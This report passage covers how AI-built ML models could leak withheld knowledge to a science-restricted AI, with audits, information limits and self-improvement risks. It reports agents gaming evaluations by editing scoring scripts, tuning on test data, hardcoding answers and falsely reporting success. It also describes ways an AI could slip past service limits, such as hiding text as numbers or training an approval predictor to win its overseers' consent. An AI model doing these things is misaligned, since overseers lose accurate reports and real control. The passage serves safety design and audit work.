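In the forest carbon benchmark, the published model forecasts one year at a time and uses each forecast as an input to the next, so errors build up over 40 years. Without guidance, Claude Opus kept this design and averaged 14 copies of it, which took about 49 GPU-hours to train and improved the score by 14.7%. With guidance, it switched to a network that predicts all the years at once. Eight copies trained in under six GPU-hours, improved the score by 35.3% and made predictions about 500 times faster. An ecologist could notice that the forecasts drift further from reality each year, but probably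 wouldn't know that a different kind of network would help.

### Builders that cheat or fool themselves

In an early version of AGENT4SCI, the team gave an agent the original paper, code and data for 12 tasks, and the agent gamed the evaluation in five of them. It reported scores on a favourable part of the test set, used test data to choose its model, changed the scoring script or wrote the final answers directly into the code. The team doesn't assume the agent meant to deceive. Research code often has no fixed data split or clear metric, and an agent told to raise a score will find such gaps.

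In the final version, the team rebuilt each benchmark with fixed splits and kept the test data out of the agent's environment. When the 12 hours ended, one separate agent scored the saved model on the test data and another read the full log for signs of cheating. The auditors flagged no runs. To test the auditing, the team had models from three companies recheck 40 of the runs. They also flagged none, and all three caught the five known cases of cheating from the early version. These checks could still have missed subtler cheating.

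A builder can overfit the validation data even when the test data is hidden from it. In a three-day run on forest carbon, Codex blended predictions from dozens of models. It reduced the validation error by 37%, but the model it submitted did 25% worse than the published model on the test data.

Failures can also look like successes. In *HarmonyCell*, Huang, Tsoi and colleagues (2026) gave two general coding agents single-cell datasets whose labels followed different conventions. Neither agent produced a valid run in 20 attempts. One agent reported success in 15% of attempts and the other in 25%, after inventing random data or calculating the validation score improperly. A system designed for this kind of data produced valid runs 95% of the time. A science-restricted AI that received one of these false reports would see an ordinary reply with a plausible score, which is another reason not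 to let the builder do the scoring.

### Physical laws in the training objective

The power-flow benchmark is the best case for asking whether a scientist could supply the missing idea. An electricity grid is a network of junctions, called buses, joined by lines. At each bus the operator knows two of four quantities (the size and angle of the voltage, and the active and reactive power) and has to calculate the other two. Active power does useful work, while reactive power only moves back and forth. The solution must satisfy Kirchhoff's laws, which here mean that the power entering each bus equals the power leaving it. For active power, the imbalance at bus i is

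Δpᵢ = pᵢ − |vᵢ| Σⱼ |vⱼ| (Gᵢⱼ cos θᵢⱼ + Bᵢⱼ sin θᵢⱼ)

Here pᵢ is the power that generators supply at the bus minus the power that customers draw, |vᵢ| is the size of the voltage, θᵢⱼ is the difference in voltage angle between two buses, and G and B describe the lines. A similar formula gives the reactive imbalance Δqᵢ. Rivera, Bhagavathula and colleagues (2025), in *PFΔ*, score a model by the average over all buses of

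|ΔSᵢ| = √(Δpᵢ² + Δqᵢ²)

Calculating this score doesn't require the correct answer. Suppose a single lossless line supplies a town that needs 1 unit of power, both voltages are 1 and B is 10 (invented numbers), so the line carries 10 sin θ units. If a model predicts an angle of 0.08 radians, the line would carry 0.80, leaving the town 0.20 short. A physicist can see that the prediction is wrong without knowing that the correct angle is 0.100.

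The published model had an average imbalance of 0.39. In its best-known run, Claude Opus cut this by 64.4%, to 0.14, by adding a penalty on the squared imbalance to the training objective and changing some settings. With the written guidance, it made the imbalance the main objective, in place of the distance from stored solutions, and adjusted each prediction afterwards until the imbalance was close to zero. The average fell to 0.04, 91.0% below the published model's. Because Claude made both changes together, the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

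The published model already trained with a penalty for violating Kirchhoff's laws. Rivera and colleagues, in a paper the agent could read, also describe an earlier network that trained by minimising the imbalance directly. The agent's contribution was to rely on the laws much more heavily, which a specialist in this literature might well have suggested.

### Could a physicist have asked for it?

A physicist with no knowledge of machine learning could write down the equations and require every prediction to satisfy them, but using the equations in training takes some technical knowledge. For example, the square root in the score has no defined slope at zero, which can break training just as the model gets close to the right answer, so Claude used the squared form. Someone also has to decide how heavily to weight the equations against the stored solutions. But a service can square the imbalance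 automatically and choose the weight by tuning, so the request form could have a box for equations that every correct answer satisfies.

Current tools require the physicist to know more than that. According to its documentation, AutoGluon accepts a user's own metric and uses it in validation scores, tuning and the choice of ensemble. That helps it pick the candidate that best satisfies the equations, but doesn't necessarily train the candidates to satisfy them. XGBoost has separate settings for a custom metric and a custom training objective, so the user has to know the difference. Most services for tables also treat each row as a separate case, but the imbalance at one bus depends on the predictions for its neighbours, so the service would need a neural network that makes predictions for the whole grid together.

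The power-flow equations can have several solutions, and in some of them the voltage is too low for normal operation. A model trained only on the equations might learn to return those solutions, so the form should also ask the physicist for the normal range of each quantity, or the service should keep some solved examples in the training data.

Adjusting the predictions afterwards requires no machine learning at all. Newton's method, which engineers have long used for power flow, starts from a guess and repeatedly corrects it using the slope of the equations. For the line to the town, one step gives

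θ = 0.08 − (10 sin 0.08 − 1)/(10 cos 0.08) = 0.08 + 0.201/9.968 = 0.10015

That one step cuts the shortfall from 0.20 to less than 0.0002. A science-restricted AI could do this with any prediction it received, without informing the service.

Combining a neural network with Newton's method is useful because Newton's method needs a good starting guess. When Rivera and colleagues started it with every voltage set to 1, it solved only 65.7% of cases on a grid of 118 buses and none on a grid of 2,000. In the AGENT4SCI team's three-day test on the larger grid, Codex used a neural network's predictions as starting points and applied up to four Newton steps to each, which cut the average imbalance by 99.5%. Claude spent most of the three days adjusting learning rates and cut the imbalance by 88%.

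Only some sciences have equations like these. Nobody can write an equation that every correct map of dead trees must satisfy, so this kind of request would help most in physics, chemistry and engineering.

### Systems that write new methods

Some AI systems write scientific methods instead of choosing from a list. Google's Empirical Research Assistance, or ERA, is one example. Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025), in *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, describe how it works, and Dorfman and Brenner (2026), in *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)*, announced the paper's publication in Nature in May 2026. A language model writes a program, the system runs and scores it, and the model then rewrites one of the programs tried so far. To decide which one, the system computes for each program u

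rank(u) + c·√N / (|T|·(1 + V(u)))

where a higher rank means a better score, N is the total number of visits to all programs, |T| is the number of programs and V(u) counts the visits to u and its descendants. The constant c sets how much the system favours neglected programs. This lets it return to an old idea when a promising one stops improving.

One task was batch integration, which removes the differences between laboratories from single-cell data while keeping real biological differences. Forty of ERA's 87 methods beat every published method on a public leaderboard, and the best scored 14% higher than the best published method. ERA still did better after Aygün and colleagues automatically tuned the published methods, so its advantage didn't come only from tuning.

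The best method combined two existing tools. ComBat removes each laboratory's overall shift from the data, and BBKNN links each cell to similar cells from every laboratory. ERA ran BBKNN on data that ComBat had corrected. Aygün and colleagues then asked ERA to combine 55 pairs of methods, and 24 of the combinations outperformed both of the original methods. Combinations like these could go on a fixed service's list in advance, like the agent-written models for tables.

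For forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions over the 2024–25 season, ERA had an average error score of 26, compared with 29 for the combined forecast from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. ERA had some advantage because it used the admissions data as it stood in May 2025, while the other teams had to forecast each week from the figures available at the time. On a collection of time-series benchmarks, ERA beat every entry on the May 2025 leaderboard, mostly with boosted trees and combinations of models, which fixed AutoML services also use.

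*TusoAI* (Turcan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) summarises up to ten papers on a task, turns them into a structured list of suggestions and spends eight hours trying them. On six single-cell tasks it averaged 0.66, against 0.57 for the best published methods. On five deep learning tasks it scored 0.70, against 0.69 for expert models and 0.71 for the architecture search method DARTS, although TusoAI had a better average rank. When the data suits existing networks, a method written for the task may therefore improve little on a search over a fixed space of architectures.

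Knowledge of the field mattered most for the unusual biological data. When Turcan and colleagues removed the paper summaries, the average score over five tasks fell from 0.66 to 0.46. Nearly all the loss was on the three single-cell tasks, while the score for diagnosis from heart recordings improved. On one of the single-cell tasks, TusoAI's gains came partly from modelling dropout, where sequencing misses genes that are active in a cell. A biologist knows about dropout and could mention it in a request, but the service would need a model that can use the information.

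Sometimes a scientist only needs to contribute a column in a table. pgBoost uses boosted trees to predict which gene a genetic variant affects. TusoAI added six new measures of the distance between variant and gene, including whether the variant lies within 50,000 DNA letters of the gene's start, and these raised pgBoost's score against one set of known variant-gene links by 13.8%. A geneticist could propose such columns without knowing how the trees work. But TusoAI tried 511 combinations, and an AI could not run that search itself through a service that allows only a handful of scores. The AI could instead send many candidate columns in one request and have the service select among them.

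AlphaFold 2, from 2020, includes a layer that an architecture search could not have found, because the search space would have consisted of parts that people had already invented. The model keeps a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids (the building blocks of a protein). The layer updates each entry using other pairs that form a triangle with it, because the distance from A to C can't exceed the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C. Any physicist knows that rule, but turning it into a network layer that trained well took a team of machine learning specialists. A science-restricted AI with a good library could still use AlphaFold, so it would mainly lose the chance to invent the next such model.

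### Noticing that a model is wrong

An AI that cannot inspect a model can still check the model's answers against what it knows about the world. For docking, which predicts how a drug molecule sits against a protein, *PoseBusters* (2023) presents software that tests whether a predicted molecule has normal bond lengths, flat aromatic rings and the correct handedness, and whether any of its atoms overlap the protein. A chemist can understand and apply all of these checks without access to the model.

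PoseBusters compared five deep learning methods with two standard docking programs. None of the five beat the standard programs once it counted physical plausibility and tested proteins unlike those in the training data. *Assessing the potential of deep learning for protein-ligand docking* (2024) later found that newer models such as AlphaFold 3, which predict the protein and the drug together, beat conventional docking on the PoseBusters benchmark. The checks remain useful because they don't depend on how a model works.

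A prediction can obey every law and still be wrong, so the AI needs other checks as well:

| Check | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Physical laws | Power balances at every bus | Solutions that obey the laws but never occur in practice |
| Known cases | Compounds the AI measured and left out of the request | Errors on unfamiliar compounds |
| Known trends | Solubility falls as a molecule's carbon chain grows | Errors of size, when the direction is right |
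| Errors by group | Forecast error for each year or each instrument | Problems that affect every group equally |
| Shuffled answers | Measurements assigned to the wrong molecules | Faults in the data itself |

The last check is a negative control. The AI shuffles the measured values so that they no longer match their molecules, then submits the data as an ordinary request. No model should predict shuffled values better than always guessing their average would. A good score would mean that test answers had leaked into training or that the builder had made up the score, as the agents in HarmonyCell did. The service could run this control itself, but the AI has more reason to trust the result if it sends the data without saying that it is shuffled.

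Finding the cause is harder. The AI can find many faults in its own data. Predictions that are badly wrong for one instrument suggest a calibration error, and predictions that are wrong by a factor of 1,000 suggest mixed units. The AI is much less likely to recognise a fault in the model, but the service can run some standard tests, such as training on half the data and then on all of it. If the error is lower with all the data, more measurements would probably help. If the model does badly even on its training rows, the inputs may lack the necessary information or the training may have failed, and trying another type of model can help to tell which. The service can return the conclusion in plain words without the training record.

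Removing automated diagnosis from TusoAI lowered its average benchmark score only from 0.66 to 0.64. But benchmarks come with clean data and a working score, and they leave out most of the ways real projects fail. In HarmonyCell, the two general agents failed to load the data properly in 35% and 45% of their attempts, before model design began.

Standard tests also can't identify a remedy that the service doesn't contain. They could confirm that the forest forecasts get worse each year, but someone would still have to think of predicting all the years together. Requests that keep failing the scientific checks should therefore go to a person who knows machine learning, like the requests that no library model fits.

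## Testing whether the service teaches machine learning

Every reply that helps a science-restricted AI judge a model also gives it some information about models. A single reply reveals little, but an AI doing research might send thousands of requests. The designer needs to know how much ML knowledge the replies could convey together, then test whether the AI has learned any of it.

### How much a reply can carry

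If the service can return only k different replies, each reply carries at most log₂(k) bits, however cleverly the AI words its requests. For example, if each reply names the winner among 50 configurations (a type of model and its settings), it carries at most log₂(50) = 5.64 bits. At that rate, 1,000 replies carry at most about 5,600 bits, the size of 700 characters of plain text.

The true figure is usually lower because some replies are more likely than others. If the service picks the same configuration 90% of the time and spreads the rest evenly over the other 49, the average reply carries

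H = −0.9 log₂(0.9) − 0.1 log₂(0.1/49) ≈ 1.03 bits

and 1,000 requests carry about 1,000 bits. A service that always uses the same foundation model reveals nothing through its choice.

The same arithmetic works for other kinds of reply:

| Reply | Possible values | Most it can carry |
|---|---|---|
| Rough grade | 3 | 1.6 bits |
| Error code from a fixed list | 30 | 4.9 bits |
| Name of the winning configuration | 50 | 5.6 bits |
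| Score to three decimal places | 1,000 | 10 bits |
| Predictions for 200 molecules, three digits each | 1,000 for each molecule | 2,000 bits |
| Free-text note of 1,000 characters | 95 for each character | 6,600 bits |
| Network with a million weights | 32 bits for each weight | 32 million bits |

The limit has to cover everything the AI can observe, including response time, since a slow reply may mean a large ensemble. Sending replies at fixed times removes that clue.

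Documentation and error messages need the most rewriting because they are usually written in ML terms. A manual describes the available models and when to use each, and a crash report may include the name of the layer that failed or advice to use a smaller batch. The designer should write new documentation in scientific terms and replace raw errors with a short list of codes, such as "too few measurements" or "units missing".

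### A search that found learning algorithms

Replies that contain a model or its code can carry far more, including the method itself. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) searched for complete learning algorithms instead of choosing among existing ones. Each candidate was a short program with three parts: one set up the variables, one turned an example into a prediction, and one updated the variables using the right answer. The programs could use 65 mathematical operations that people typically learn by the end of high school. The list excluded derivatives and all ML concepts.

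The search began with empty programs. At each step it drew a small random sample from the population, copied the best program in the sample with a random change, and deleted the oldest program in the population. On artificial tasks whose answers came from small neural networks hidden from the search, it rediscovered a two-layer network trained by backpropagation, in a program of 14 instructions. In a larger experiment, it searched for programs that could tell two kinds of object apart in tiny images. The best one reached 84.1% accuracy, compared with 82.2% for a hand-designed two-layer network. The search had found known techniques such as averaging the weights over training.

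A service that returned such a program would give the AI a way of training neural networks, while one that ran the program itself would return only predictions about the AI's own data. A capable AI could interpret the program even if its code were messy, as Real and colleagues did with theirs. They stripped out redundant instructions, looked for pieces that recurred in separate searches, and then removed or transplanted those pieces to see what each one did.

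The experiments also show why a count of bits can mislead a designer, since a short hint can help a great deal if the reader already knows the mathematics. Real and colleagues found that good algorithms for even a trivial task can be as rare as one in 10¹² programs. Picking out one program in 10¹² takes only log₂(10¹²), or about 40 bits, which seven replies from the 50-configuration service could carry. The 14-instruction program for backpropagation would take about 280 bits at 20 bits per instruction, so 5,600 bits could spell it out 20 times if the sender could choose what to put in them.

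Counting bits can also exaggerate the danger. When the search used a single artificial task, the winning program contained the hidden network's 72 weights. At 32 bits each, these weights take up about 2,300 bits, eight times as many as the general program, but they are useless on any other task. The search found a way to learn the weights only when it had to handle many tasks at once, such as 100.

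The 5,600 bits from the model-building service are more like those weights, because the service chooses a configuration for how well it fits the data, not for what it would teach. An AI that asks 1,000 times about one family of molecules learns mostly about those molecules. But if it asks about 1,000 unrelated datasets and sees the winning configuration each time, it could work out which kinds of model suit which kinds of data, which is part of an expert's knowledge. The service can check for requests unrelated to the AI's project.

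Neutral labels also help. A mathematician could probably guess roughly how a method works from the name "gradient-boosted trees" but not from "Model 17", even though both labels carry the same number of bits.

### Withheld knowledge can return in the prompt

The filtering experiments showed that an AI can still use withheld knowledge that appears in its context, the text available to it while it works. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions about biological threats, which a language model wrote from the abstracts of research papers. In the "closed-book" version, their filtered models received only the question. In the "open-book" version, they also received the abstract, and they did well.

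O'Brien and colleagues stopped the models from using the abstracts by adding circuit breaking, a kind of training that scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen subject, but it stopped working after they fine-tuned the models on biothreat text. Circuit breaking would also suit ML badly, because an AI that could not process text about predictive models might not understand the service's replies.

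Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that the problem affects even a perfect removal method. They use "ununlearning" to mean supplying removed or never-learned knowledge through the prompt. In their example, a model knows that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big striped cat, and that a zebra is big and striped and gallops. If a developer removes the idea of a tiger, the model still needs "big" and "striped" to understand zebras, so a user can define a tiger in one sentence and the model can reason about it again.

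This is an argument, not an experiment, but it fits ML closely because physicists need the mathematics behind backpropagation for other purposes. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) add in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* that a model might recombine harmless knowledge into the removed ability without a user's help. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers must also filter what goes into and comes out of a model. Here that means checking the service's replies.

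Related material helps a model much less than the missing facts do. In *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms*, Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya (2026) took language models that had unlearned hazardous knowledge and showed them worked questions on the same or neighbouring subjects before each test question. Most of the models still scored at about the level of guessing, but with one unlearning method, much of the suppressed biology came back. The result is weaker than it looks because unlearning had also badly damaged the models' knowledge of harmless neighbouring topics, so some of them may have been unable to use the examples. Still, it suggests that the designer should worry most about what the replies explain.

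Teaching a whole skill through the prompt is harder than supplying a fact. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a 13-billion-parameter language model on English text from before 1931, when digital computers did not exist. They gave models of this kind a few example Python functions and 100 tries at each problem in a programming test. These models solved far fewer problems than models trained on modern text, and all their correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to the examples. Given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places, one model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

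The old-text models improved slowly but steadily with size. An AI good enough for scientific research would be much more capable and would already know how to program, so it would probably learn far more from a few examples of ML code.

### What written ML knowledge adds to an agent

The closest evidence on the value of ML documentation comes from agents that can look things up. In *AutoMind*, Luo, Ou and colleagues (2026) built a knowledge base for an agent that enters data science competitions. It contains recent research papers and 3,237 forum posts in which people explained their solutions to 455 Kaggle competitions. For each new task, the agent retrieves advice from similar tasks, excluding solutions to the task itself.

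They tested the agent on 15 competitions from MLE-bench, with and without the knowledge base, and measured the share of human entrants it beat:

| Competitions | With knowledge base | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65% | 54% |
| Medium | 33% | 21% |
| Hard | 26% | 24% |
| All | 41% | 33% |

The difference was largest on a scientific problem outside this set, a 2024 competition to predict which small molecules bind to certain proteins. The agent's average precision, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, was 0.39 with the knowledge base and 0.19 without it. The agent used the knowledge base to find two papers on drug binding and built a network that takes the structure of the molecule and the protein as input. Without the knowledge base, it calculated summary statistics for each molecule and fed them to a simpler network.

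The benefit was less certain for *AutoMLGen*, another competition agent. *AutoMLGen* (2025) reports that a knowledge base raised the share of competitions in which the agent won a medal from 40.9% to 50.0%. But the test covered only 22 competitions, with one run of each, so the gain is two medals.

Both agents ran on language models that had already learned ML in training. An AI without that background might gain more, because more of the advice would be new, or less, because it couldn't follow it. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to expect more. When agents received short expert guides for 87 tasks in fields from chemistry to finance, their average pass rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%. The gain was 28.8 points in natural science but only 11.6 in software engineering, which the models already knew well. The weakest model gained 4.1 points. A strong AI with a gap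 in its knowledge therefore probably has the most to gain from a good manual.

Shortening the manual would not make it safe. In the same tests, Li and colleagues found that compact and standard-length guides added about 20 points, while comprehensive ones added 0.7. On one task involving a language model's prefix cache, which stores earlier computation for reuse, guidance raised the pass rate from 1.9% to 94.4%. Relevance seems to matter more than volume. When *AgenticSciML* (2025) replaced the useful entries in an agent's knowledge base with random ones, the agent often retrieved papers about unrelated problems. With no knowledge base, it still found similar ideas on the one task tested, but after more trial and error.

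### Learning that ends with the session and learning that lasts

An AI normally loses what it reads in a reply when the session ends, but during the session it can learn a good deal from repeated scores. *Beyond Solution-Centric Search* (2026) describes an ML agent that keeps revising a summary of what it has learned from its experiments. Without that summary, the agent's medal rate fell from 66.7% to 53.3%. The set of tasks was small, so the difference may be only a couple of competitions. The service needs to cap the number of scores anyway to keep them reliable, and the cap also limits this kind of learning.

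Notes let an AI keep what it learns without any change to its weights. In *Learning to Accumulate Knowledge with Mutual Information* (2026), one system wrote a bank of advice from earlier tasks, and the advice improved eight different models at simulated household chores and online shopping without further training. One AI's notes can therefore teach other AIs. *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Agentic Science* (2026) describes an agent that prepared for MLE-bench by drawing lessons from 407 other Kaggle competitions. A science-restricted AI with a permanent notebook could build a similar collection from the replies to its own requests, if they contained enough detail.

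AIs used to be poor at writing such advice for themselves. When Li and colleagues had three agents write their own guides before starting a task, the agents did 8 to 12 points worse than with no guide. But *Skill∞* (2026) describes an automatic way of optimising guides. Agents using the optimised guides had a pass rate of 60.7% on the same benchmark, against 56.4% with guides written by people and 45.5% with none. People should therefore be able to read the AI's notes and delete anything about how models work, while leaving the scientific results.

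The most lasting way the service could teach an AI machine learning is through training, because developers often train new versions of an AI on records of earlier work. *MLExpert* (2026) shows what training on ML records could do. It trained a model on general agent work, then on ML engineering, and finally with feedback from running the model's own code. The model's medal rate on the 22 easiest competitions in MLE-bench rose from 37.9% to 72.7%.

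Filtering makes a model harder to teach in this way, but a busy service could eventually produce more text than the 300 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues tried. If an AI sends 1,000 requests a day and each leaves 2,000 tokens of logs, the service produces that much text in 150 days. Developers can make relearning harder still by combining filtering with training steps that push a model away from the withheld subject, as *DETER* (2026) does, though it tested only medical knowledge in models of up to about a billion parameters. Keeping the service's records out of all later training would be simpler.

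### An audit before and after use

None of this evidence measures how much an AI would learn from a particular service, so the designer has to test this. In the basic audit, the designer examines the AI's ML knowledge and engineering skill, has it do scientific work with the service for some weeks, and examines it again with the service switched off. A copy of the same AI does the same work without the service, as a control.

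The first examination is necessary because filters miss things. Levine and colleagues tried to remove everything written after 1930, but their model still knew about the Second World War and the United Nations. The control is necessary because the AI may learn ML without the service, by experimenting in code or even running a search like AutoML-Zero's. The control may learn more than the AI with the service, since it cannot order a model and so has a reason to try building one.

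The knowledge test should include only questions that an AI cannot answer from clues in their format. O'Brien and colleagues scored 46% on a public four-choice test of biothreat knowledge just by always picking the longest answer. They dropped every question that three language models could answer from the choices alone, and auditors could do the same with ML questions.

Direct questions are not enough, however. Diamant and colleagues found that unlearning methods with nearly identical scores on direct questions differed greatly when testers tried harder to extract the knowledge. The engineering test should therefore ask the AI to build something. MLE-bench is a natural source of tasks, and *Praxist* (2026) lists 22 of its 75 competitions as low complexity, 38 as medium and 15 as high. But an AI without ML knowledge might win no medals before or after using the service, and the audit would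 miss a real improvement. Auditors should add easier tasks, such as training a small network on a clean table or finding out why a model does well on its training data but badly on new data.

The audit also needs a group that is certain to learn something, to show that the tests can detect it. One copy of the AI could read a short ML guide written by an expert. The scores below are invented:

| What the AI had during its work | Knowledge questions answered correctly | Engineering tasks completed |
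|---|---|---|
| First examination, before any work | 34% | 4% |
| No service | 35% | 7% |
| Service returning predictions and rough grades | 36% | 7% |
| Service returning model names, settings and logs | 43% | 15% |
| Short ML guide | 52% | 27% |

The leak is the difference between an AI with the service and the control:

leak = (score after using the service) − (score after the same work without it)

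Using the predictions-only service raised the AI's score by one point on the knowledge test and not at all on the engineering test. Using the service that returns names, settings and logs raised it by eight points on each. Reading the guide raised the scores by 17 and 20 points, so the more detailed service taught the AI nearly half as much as the guide did. The designer could remove the names, settings and logs one at a time and repeat the audit to find which one matters.

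The one-point difference may be luck. With 2,000 questions for each copy and about 40% answered correctly, the standard error of the difference is

√(2 × 0.4 × 0.6 / 2,000) ≈ 0.015

so the 95% margin is about three points either way. The designer should decide before the audit how large a leak is acceptable. If the limit is five points, the first service passes, because even the top of its range is four. Failing to find a statistically significant difference is not a pass by itself, since a tiny test would never find one.

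Engineering tests need many repeats. *Praxist* ran each of its agents through MLE-bench only once, and notes that single runs don't show how much results vary. If each copy of the AI tries 22 tasks once and completes about 7% of them, the margin of error is about 15 points, too wide to detect the eight-point leak. Twenty attempts at each task would cut the margin to between three and four points at best. It could stay wider because attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together.

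The auditors should run the second examination under three conditions: with the AI's full session history, in a new session with its notes, and in a new session without them. A gain that appears only with the session history is a smaller problem, because shorter sessions would limit it. If the gain persists in a new session with the notes, the auditors should check or delete the notes. If the AI does better than the control even without the history or notes, its weights must have changed, probably because the service's records got into its training.

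In that last case, the auditors can also measure how easily a model relearns what it lost, as Barez and colleagues suggest. They can fine-tune a copy of the AI and a copy of the control on the same ML textbook. If the AI that used the service needs much less text to reach the same score, it has kept something that the ordinary questions missed.

Averages can also hide a serious leak. Suppose the AI with the service trains a working neural network from scratch in several attempts, and the control never does. The average might rise by only two points, but the AI would have gained a skill that its developers meant to withhold, and the auditors should treat that as a leak regardless of the average.

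Ordinary scientific work may not reveal everything the AI could learn, so the audit should include a copy of the AI that the auditors instruct to learn as much about ML as it can from the replies. If that copy also stays within the limit, the designer can be fairly confident about normal use. The result holds only for the AI that the auditors tested, because a more capable successor could learn more from the same replies. The designer should therefore repeat the audit before connecting a successor.

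## Testing whether the service lets the AI build more capable AI

An AI could pass all of those audits and still gain abilities its developers never meant it to have. Suppose the developers of a science-restricted AI left out knowledge of people so that it could not manipulate its overseers. The AI keeps records of the experiments it has proposed, including their cost and hazards, the length of each proposal, and whether the overseers approved it. It sends 300 of these records to the service as an ordinary table, asks for approval predictions for 50 new drafts, and submits the draft with the highest predicted chance of approval. A tabular foundation model could make these predictions in a second or two. The AI would learn no ML, but it would have the kind of human model that Kumar and Garrabrant wanted researchers to avoid.

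### Safety guarantees that don't carry over

This is a simple case of Hubinger's warning that a model confined to its sandbox could create models that are not confined. Hubinger describes the difficulty as one of "forwarding" safety guarantees. Developers may have good evidence that one model is safe, but this is little evidence that a second model is safe if the first one trained or found it. Hubinger thinks the problem affects every method of checking what a model is really trying to do, but is especially bad for STEM AI.

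Hubinger tentatively suggests two remedies. Developers could try to stop any trained model from becoming an optimiser, meaning a system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal. Or they could allow optimisers but make sure each one is "myopic", so that it judges its output by a fixed standard and ignores later consequences.

A model-building service can get close to myopia by offering only supervised learning, which trains models against fixed, known answers. Reinforcement learning (RL) discourages myopia because it trains a system by trial and error to collect rewards over many steps. A ban on optimisers would be harder to apply, because tabular foundation models work out how to predict from the rows they receive. A strict ban might therefore exclude the best service for small tables.

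Neither remedy would prevent the approval predictor, because it is myopic and has no goals, so the designer also has to control what the created models are about.

### Drexler's case for bounded services

Drexler (2019) is more optimistic about services. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler argues that AI development consists of loosely connected tasks, such as designing training algorithms, searching for architectures and designing chips, none of which needs a system that can do everything. AI could automate each task separately, and the technology as a whole would improve rapidly without any single agent rewriting itself. On this view, AI development could produce self-improving agents but doesn't need them.

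Drexler also points out that a learning algorithm usually produces a system that doesn't contain the algorithm. For example, a solubility model from an AutoML pipeline can't train another model. So most of the models a science-restricted AI orders would probably be harmless.

The argument is weaker for the AI that uses the service. Drexler says that a service built for bounded tasks would gain nothing from goals that help with almost any long-term plan, such as acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown. But he says that human organisations or AI agents using such services might well pursue those goals. A science-restricted AI that works on long projects is that kind of user. Drexler also lists the risk that advanced services could make dangerous agents easier to develop. The designer therefore has to limit what the AI can achieve through a long series of requests, even if each request is harmless.

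### Automated search already improves AI

Such limits matter more because automated methods can already improve AI itself. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) describes a computer search for an RL rule, the formula that determines how an agent changes after each experience. People had always designed these rules by hand. The discovered rule makes agents predict useful things that nobody specified, such as upcoming large rewards and how varied their own future choices will be. According to *Paper Notes* (2026), a reader's summary of the article, the rule beat the hand-designed ones on a benchmark of Atari games. It also worked on benchmarks that the search had never used, including the adventure game NetHack. A second search, on a wider range of environments, found a better rule.

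AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind (2025) introduced in May 2025, searches for better programs in much the same way as ERA. Google Cloud reports that AlphaEvolve made an important kernel in Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which shortened Gemini's training by 1%. If *f* is the share of training time that the kernel used to take, then

f × (1 − 1/1.23) = 0.01

which gives an *f* of about 5%. Large gains on one component can therefore make little difference to the whole, although AlphaEvolve can work through many components. By May 2026, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), engineers were using it regularly to design Google's next AI chips, and the payments company Klarna had used it to double the training speed of one of its largest language-model-style networks.

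Scientists want the same help. The software company Schrödinger used AlphaEvolve to make its interatomic potentials about four times faster in both training and use. A service that speeds up training code for a chemist would also speed it up for someone building a language model. AlphaEvolve has been generally available on Google Cloud since July 2026 (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025).

*Kernel-Smith* (2026) shows what such a search needs. Its agent writes GPU kernels. At each step it sees the original code, some of the best kernels so far and some unusual ones, and after each attempt it learns whether the kernel compiled, gave correct results and ran faster. A service that accepted programs and returned scores would give a science-restricted AI the same feedback. The service should therefore accept only data, not code, even though scientists would lose speedups like Schrödinger's.

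AI companies now use search as part of a wider automation of research. The *Technical primer* published by the UK's AI Security Institute in November 2026 describes agents that write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects AI systems also propose and test their own ideas, but people still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. Anthropic says its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025.

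Estimates of the effect on AI progress are less certain. Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites METR's estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores improved as much in the past year as they previously would have in two. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI help with code, with substantial uncertainty. *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop run by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, found no consensus among experts on whether progress will speed up or level off. It also warns that new data may not settle the disagreement, because the two sides assume different things about how AI research works.

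These gains come from capable agents with access to code and a lot of computing power. A frozen AutoML pipeline provides neither, so connecting one to a science-restricted AI is much less risky than connecting a coding agent.

### Limits on data and replies

The safest limits work even if the AI is trying to get round them. Drexler observes that people can fix some features of a component from outside, including its computing power and communication channels, without understanding what happens inside it. For a model-building service, the designer can set the following limits:

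| Limit | What it stops | How an AI might get round it | Science it blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No free text | Language models trained on ordinary writing | Writing text as numbers or as protein letters | Models of clinical notes and research papers |
| Fixed data only, no simulated environments | Direct training of agents | A series of ordinary regressions | Learned control of reactors, telescopes and laboratory robots |
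| Replies limited to numbers and categories | Generated text, code and model weights | Asking for one character at a time | Models that write out new proteins or molecules |
| A cap on model size | Large general-purpose models | Combining many small models | Training large protein or DNA models |
| Caps on computing power, per job and in total | Large training runs | Many small jobs, or starting from a pretrained model | The same large models, and some climate and weather models |

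A check on the type of data is easy to fool. For example, each row of a table could hold 20 consecutive characters of English, written as code numbers, with the next character in the target column. The service would treat this as a classification task and train a small language model. Text can also be encoded as protein sequences, using their 20 letters. The service could reject sequences that look nothing like known proteins, but that would also exclude some newly designed proteins, which biologists often want to test.

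Controlling where the data comes from works better. The service can collect measurements itself from registered instruments and public databases, and the AI can request specific ones without sending its own data. This would block both the hidden text and the table of approvals. It would also block data that the AI calculates, so the designer might let the service accept output from a list of approved simulation programs. Medicine and psychology would still be a problem, because their data is about people. A model that predicts which patients will stop taking a drug is useful to doctors, but it is also a model of human behaviour.

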